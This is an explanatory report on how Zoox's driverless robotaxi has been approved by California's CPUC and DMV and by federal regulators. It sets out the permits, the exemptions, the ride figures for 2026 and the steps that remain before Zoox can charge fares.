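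The dispute over certification could recur with Tesla, which has started producing the Cybercab, another vehicle without human controls. Axios considers Tesla unlikely to seek an exemption. Rob Grant, a former executive at the self-driving companies Cruise and Aurora, told Axios that NHTSA's remarks about driving software would help Tesla self-certify the car. But NHTSA challenged Zoox over equipment, and Tesla could face the same objection unless the standards change first. Sidley reports that NHTSA is revising all eight standards from which it exempted Zoox. Until it finishes, the DMV could again receive a certificate for a car that NHTSA believes no manufacturer can lawfully certify.

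## What has the CPUC let Zoox do with passengers, and when may it charge?

The CPUC has let Zoox carry members of the public since December 2018, at first only with a safety driver and since February 2024 without one. It has never let the company charge them. By early December 2026 Zoox held a federal commercial exemption and a DMV deployment permit but still lacked the CPUC deployment permit it needs to charge for rides.

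### The pilot permits

Zoox received the CPUC's first drivered pilot permit. More than 60 companies could test autonomous vehicles in California at the time, Transport Topics reported, but they could carry only employees and contractors. The permit let Zoox carry members of the public as long as a trained safety driver was ready to take over and the rides were free.

At the time, Zoox planned to launch a fully driverless service by the end of 2020, according to KQED's *Peninsula Startup Zoox Gets 1st State Permit for Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service*. It did not open rides to the public in San Francisco until November 2025, and it did not charge for a ride anywhere until August 2026.

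Zoox applied for a driverless pilot permit on July 19, 2023, five months after its employee shuttle started. The CPUC granted it on February 21, 2024. The agency added the driverless program to Zoox's existing permit, so the CPUC's *Class P Charter-Party Permit* for Zoox has an issue date of November 2021 and lists the 2024 change as an amendment. Zoox (2025) confirmed the February date in a letter to the agency. NHTSA was still investigating the robotaxi's federal certification when the CPUC approved the vehicle for public passengers.

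Zoox applied to renew the permit in September 2024, and the CPUC renewed it on December 21. The renewed *Class P Charter-Party Permit* expires on December 21, 2027. Like the previous version, it does not authorize "the acceptance of any monetary compensation" for rides in test vehicles. This wording covers more than fares, so it would presumably also stop a hotel from paying Zoox to bring its guests. The permit also prohibits taxi meters and roof lights.

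### Fitting charter-car rules to a robotaxi

The CPUC's rules for charter carriers, General Order 157-E, are written for an ordinary car with a driver. In a pilot program, CPUC staff can exempt a company from a rule for 12 months and renew the exemption once. The company must explain in writing why the exemption suits the purpose of the pilot and how its operations will be "functionally equivalent" to what the rule requires. Zoox has received three exemptions.

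| Rule | Why Zoox wanted an exemption | Why Zoox considered its practice equivalent | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers must work for a licensed carrier (Part 5.03) | It hires safety drivers through staffing firms | They get the same training and testing as its own staff | At first to April 16, 2021; now as long as the pilot lasts |
| 19-point inspection, records and related checks (Parts 4.02, 4.05, 4.06) | The robotaxi lacks some of the listed equipment | It inspects the rest and checks each vehicle daily | 12 months from December 21, 2024 |
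| Commercial registration (Part 4.01) | Its robotaxis use manufacturer plates | The plates do not affect how the vehicles operate | 12 months from February 21, 2024, then 12 more from February 20, 2025 |

The driver exemption matters only for cars with a driver's seat, such as the Highlanders. Zoox's *Exemption Request for Autonomous Vehicle TCP Pilot Passenger Service Program* (2020) argued that staffing firms could screen and hire many drivers quickly, then move them to other work when the pilot ended. Zoox's *Request for Renewal of GO 157-E Exemption* (2021), sent the day before the exemption expired, added a signed statement that the contract drivers had to take drug and alcohol tests, that the staffing firms provided workers' compensation, and that Zoox's liability insurance covered the drivers. The CPUC later stopped requiring annual renewals because it found no compelling reason to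 review pilots more often than deployed services.

Zoox got its inspection exemption in a hurry. A charter carrier must put each vehicle through a 19-point inspection before it enters service and again every 12 months or 50,000 miles, and must keep the records for three years. The robotaxi has no windshield wipers, rear-view mirrors, front seat adjuster, speedometer or steering-wheel horn and, because it is electric, no muffler or exhaust. The CPUC had approved the driverless pilot in February 2024 without an inspection exemption. On December 16, five days before the permit expired, CPUC staff told Zoox it needed one to renew. Zoox sent the request on December 18 and had the exemption by December 21.

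Much of Zoox's request for an exemption from inspection requirements was uncontroversial because it covered parts the robotaxi doesn't have or need, such as an exhaust pipe. The missing wipers and mirrors were more of a problem. Zoox (2024) told the CPUC that the robotaxi was certified to all applicable federal standards, and that California excuses autonomous vehicles from having such equipment if they otherwise comply with federal rules. Zoox had certified the vehicle, but its letter did not mention that NHTSA had been investigating the certification for 21 months. In the same month as the letter, NHTSA sent Zoox a report of apparent violations, which included the missing wipers and mirrors. Part of Zoox's case therefore depended on a claim that NHTSA disputed, although the CPUC's stated reason for the exemption was that Zoox would carry out equivalent inspections, and the permit does not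 mention federal certification.

Zoox corrected this after NHTSA granted the demonstration exemption on August 4, 2025. It discussed the change with CPUC staff on August 7 and sent a new request a week later. The new request quoted Zoox's earlier statement about certification but relied on the federal exemption instead (Zoox, 2025). It kept most of the other arguments, including a claim that neither California nor federal regulation required the missing equipment. That claim is odd because Zoox had just received an exemption from federal equipment rules, but Zoox may have meant only that the rules no longer applied to its vehicles.

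The registration problem came from Zoox's license plates, not the robotaxi's design. California requires commercial registration for vehicles that carry people for hire, but Zoox was using plates that let a manufacturer drive its vehicles without ordinary registration. Zoox (2024) pointed out that the DMV already allowed it to test with these plates, and said it would register its robotaxis commercially from the 2024 model year. A year later, it had not done so. It asked for another exemption and said registration would begin later in 2025. The CPUC granted the new exemption one day before the first ran out.

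### What replaced the 12-month exemptions?

The inspection exemption was due to expire on December 21, 2025, and the registration exemption on February 20, 2026. Zoox kept carrying passengers after both dates, but it is unclear what replaced the exemptions because the latest published version of the permit dates from February 2025.

CPUC staff may have renewed the inspection exemption for a second year, perhaps in response to the August 2025 letter. They are less likely to have renewed the registration exemption, because the rules allow 24 months at most and Zoox had used them up. Zoox may have registered the robotaxis by then, as it had said it would.

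A proposed rule change would remove most of the problem. The CPUC opened a new rulemaking on autonomous passenger service in August 2025, and Commissioner Matthew Baker published a draft decision on September 4, 2026. The draft, the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), acknowledges that pilots often outlast the 24-month limit, so staff must repeatedly review routine exemptions. It notes that nobody has contested these exemptions and that they have caused no safety problems. Under Baker's proposal, an exemption would last as long as the company's authorization, unless the facts behind it changed.

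The draft also says that a company needs no inspection exemption for missing equipment that neither state nor federal law requires. Federal standards normally require wipers and mirrors, so this provision would probably cover Zoox's robotaxi only while it has an exemption from NHTSA. The current exemption ends in July 2028.

The commissioners could vote on the draft as early as October 8, but it has no legal effect until they approve it. On October 30, KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles* reported that the CPUC was still adopting the rules. By early December, there was no public sign that it had adopted them.

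### Free rides in San Francisco and Santa Monica

Zoox began offering free robotaxi rides to the San Francisco public in November 2025, through an early rider program. It had held the CPUC's driverless pilot permit for 21 months by then, so waiting for the CPUC's permission cannot have delayed the launch. Zoox had received the demonstration exemption only about three months earlier.

Companies in the pilot file quarterly reports with the CPUC. Platform Aeronaut, a website that compiles them, gives these figures for Zoox in the first half of 2026:

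| Month | Trips | Passengers | Miles with passengers | Share of all miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 5,476 | 6,562 | 9,024 | 25% |
| February | 7,441 | 8,759 | 12,160 | 29% |
| March | 11,036 | 13,082 | 18,127 | 32% |
| April | 10,209 | 12,361 | 16,833 | 32% |
| May | 12,856 | 15,540 | 30,884 | 45% |
| June | 13,386 | 16,047 | 33,092 | 43% |

Zoox provided 60,404 trips over the six months, and the monthly number more than doubled. The average trip grew from 1.6 miles in January to 2.5 in June. The vehicles drove the rest of their miles while waiting for requests or going to pick someone up, so the rising share in the last column means Zoox was using them more efficiently. The totals include some trips with a safety driver, but about 98% of the individual trip records for April through June were for driverless trips.

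Zoox's service is still small. Waymo completed about 1.37 million paid trips in California in June, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* (2026), roughly 100 times as many trips as Zoox. Demand for free rides is also a poor guide to how many people would pay for one.

Hall reported that after its November 2026 start in Santa Monica, Zoox plans to open a Los Angeles waiting list in 2027 and then start an early rider program there. The first Santa Monica riders include employees' families and friends, so these rides probably fall under the pilot permit. That permit covers the whole state, so Zoox would not have needed a new one. Zoox only has to tell the CPUC within one business day of the DMV changing the company's approved operating area or conditions.

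Santa Monica could not have vetoed the launch, but a city can still make a robotaxi company's operations harder. In November 2025 its council declared overnight work at two Waymo charging lots a public nuisance, after neighbors complained about beeping and glare. Waymo sued, and the city countersued. A judge barred the overnight work in July 2026, but an appeals court put that order on hold in September. Zoox also needs places to charge and clean its vehicles. The city manager, Oliver Chi, praised the company's "measured, collaborative approach". Uber and Lyft drivers and public employees rallied outside the CPUC's October 29 meeting to demand that cities have power over the service itself.

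### What Zoox still needs before it can charge

Zoox already has the DMV permit. The DMV probably granted it between late August 2026, when Road to Autonomy reported that Zoox had only driverless testing authority, and early November. Zoox can charge only in the area the permit covers.

Zoox still needs a driverless deployment permit from the CPUC. To apply, it must submit a Tier 3 advice letter, a formal filing that includes its passenger safety plan and a map of its DMV-approved area. If Zoox wants strangers to share a robotaxi, the plan must explain how it will prevent and respond to assault and harassment, a particular concern when passengers sit facing each other with no driver present. Anyone may protest within 20 days. CPUC staff then review the filing and draft a resolution for the commissioners to vote on.

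Protesters can argue that an application contains material errors or would break the law, but they cannot use a protest to reopen policies the CPUC has already settled. Staff rejected San Diego's objections to Waymo's expansion for this reason.

Waymo's first application took eight months. If Zoox had applied at the start of December 2026 and waited as long, it could have started charging in August 2027. There was no public sign that Zoox had applied. Later expansions can go faster because staff may approve them without a vote. The California Public Utilities Commission took six weeks to approve Waymo's expansion to Los Angeles in 2024 and about eight weeks to approve another on the San Francisco Peninsula in 2025, but approval of Waymo's most recent expansion took much longer.

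Zoox may also have two smaller problems. Baker's draft says full deployment requires commercial registration, so any robotaxis still on manufacturer plates would need new plates. Under the current rules, staff can grant exemptions only for pilots, so the commissioners would have to approve any inspection exemption Zoox needs for paid service. They could presumably do so when they vote on the permit. Baker's draft would make their approval of the exemption unnecessary.

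The CPUC does not seem to be planning tougher rules for vehicles without manual controls. Baker's draft puts off major changes because there is little data so far on how such vehicles affect passengers. It would require an updated safety plan and passenger notice whenever a company adds a new type of vehicle to its driverless service. Passengers must already see a photo of the vehicle before they agree to ride. Zoox, Waymo and Volkswagen opposed any further notice or consent rules for purpose-built vehicles.

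### Three California rides and one in Las Vegas

The approvals for a Zoox ride depend on who is riding, where, and whether anyone pays. The table compares three rides in the robotaxi.

| Approval | Employee ride, Foster City, 2023 | Free public ride, San Francisco, November 2025 | Paid public ride, San Francisco, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | Zoox's own certification, which NHTSA disputed | Demonstration exemption | Commercial exemption: granted |
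| DMV | Driverless testing permit, amended to include the robotaxi | Driverless testing permit covering the area | Deployment permit covering the area: Zoox has a permit |
| CPUC | Apparently none | Driverless pilot permit, with inspection and registration exemptions | Driverless deployment permit: missing |

Zoox's free rides in San Francisco, unlike its employee shuttle, required approval from all three agencies. The date matters because the published inspection exemption expired that December.

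Zoox needs a separate approval from each agency to charge for rides. In *Amazon's Zoox is the first steering wheel-free robotaxi to get regulatory approval*, Moon (2026) described NHTSA's July 2026 decision as permission to charge, but it is permission only under federal law. Zoox's San Francisco rides were still free in September, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026), and in late November Hall still described the service as an early rider program.

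Zoox was charging for rides in Las Vegas within weeks of the federal decision. Inland News Today's *Amazon's Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (2026) reported that, according to a spokesperson, paid rides would start there in August and other markets would follow as the company met state requirements. Nevada has its own permits for commercial service, and its transportation authority granted them to Tesla, Waymo and an Uber subsidiary that summer. Zoox presumably already had its state approval, so the federal exemption was the last approval it needed.

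In September Zoox also began its first airport service, in Las Vegas (Williams, 2026, *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone*). It could not offer airport service in San Francisco even for free, because the CPUC does not allow driverless pilot services at airports. Baker's draft would lift that ban for companies that have the airport's written permission, DMV approval for the roads and a safety plan that covers the airport.
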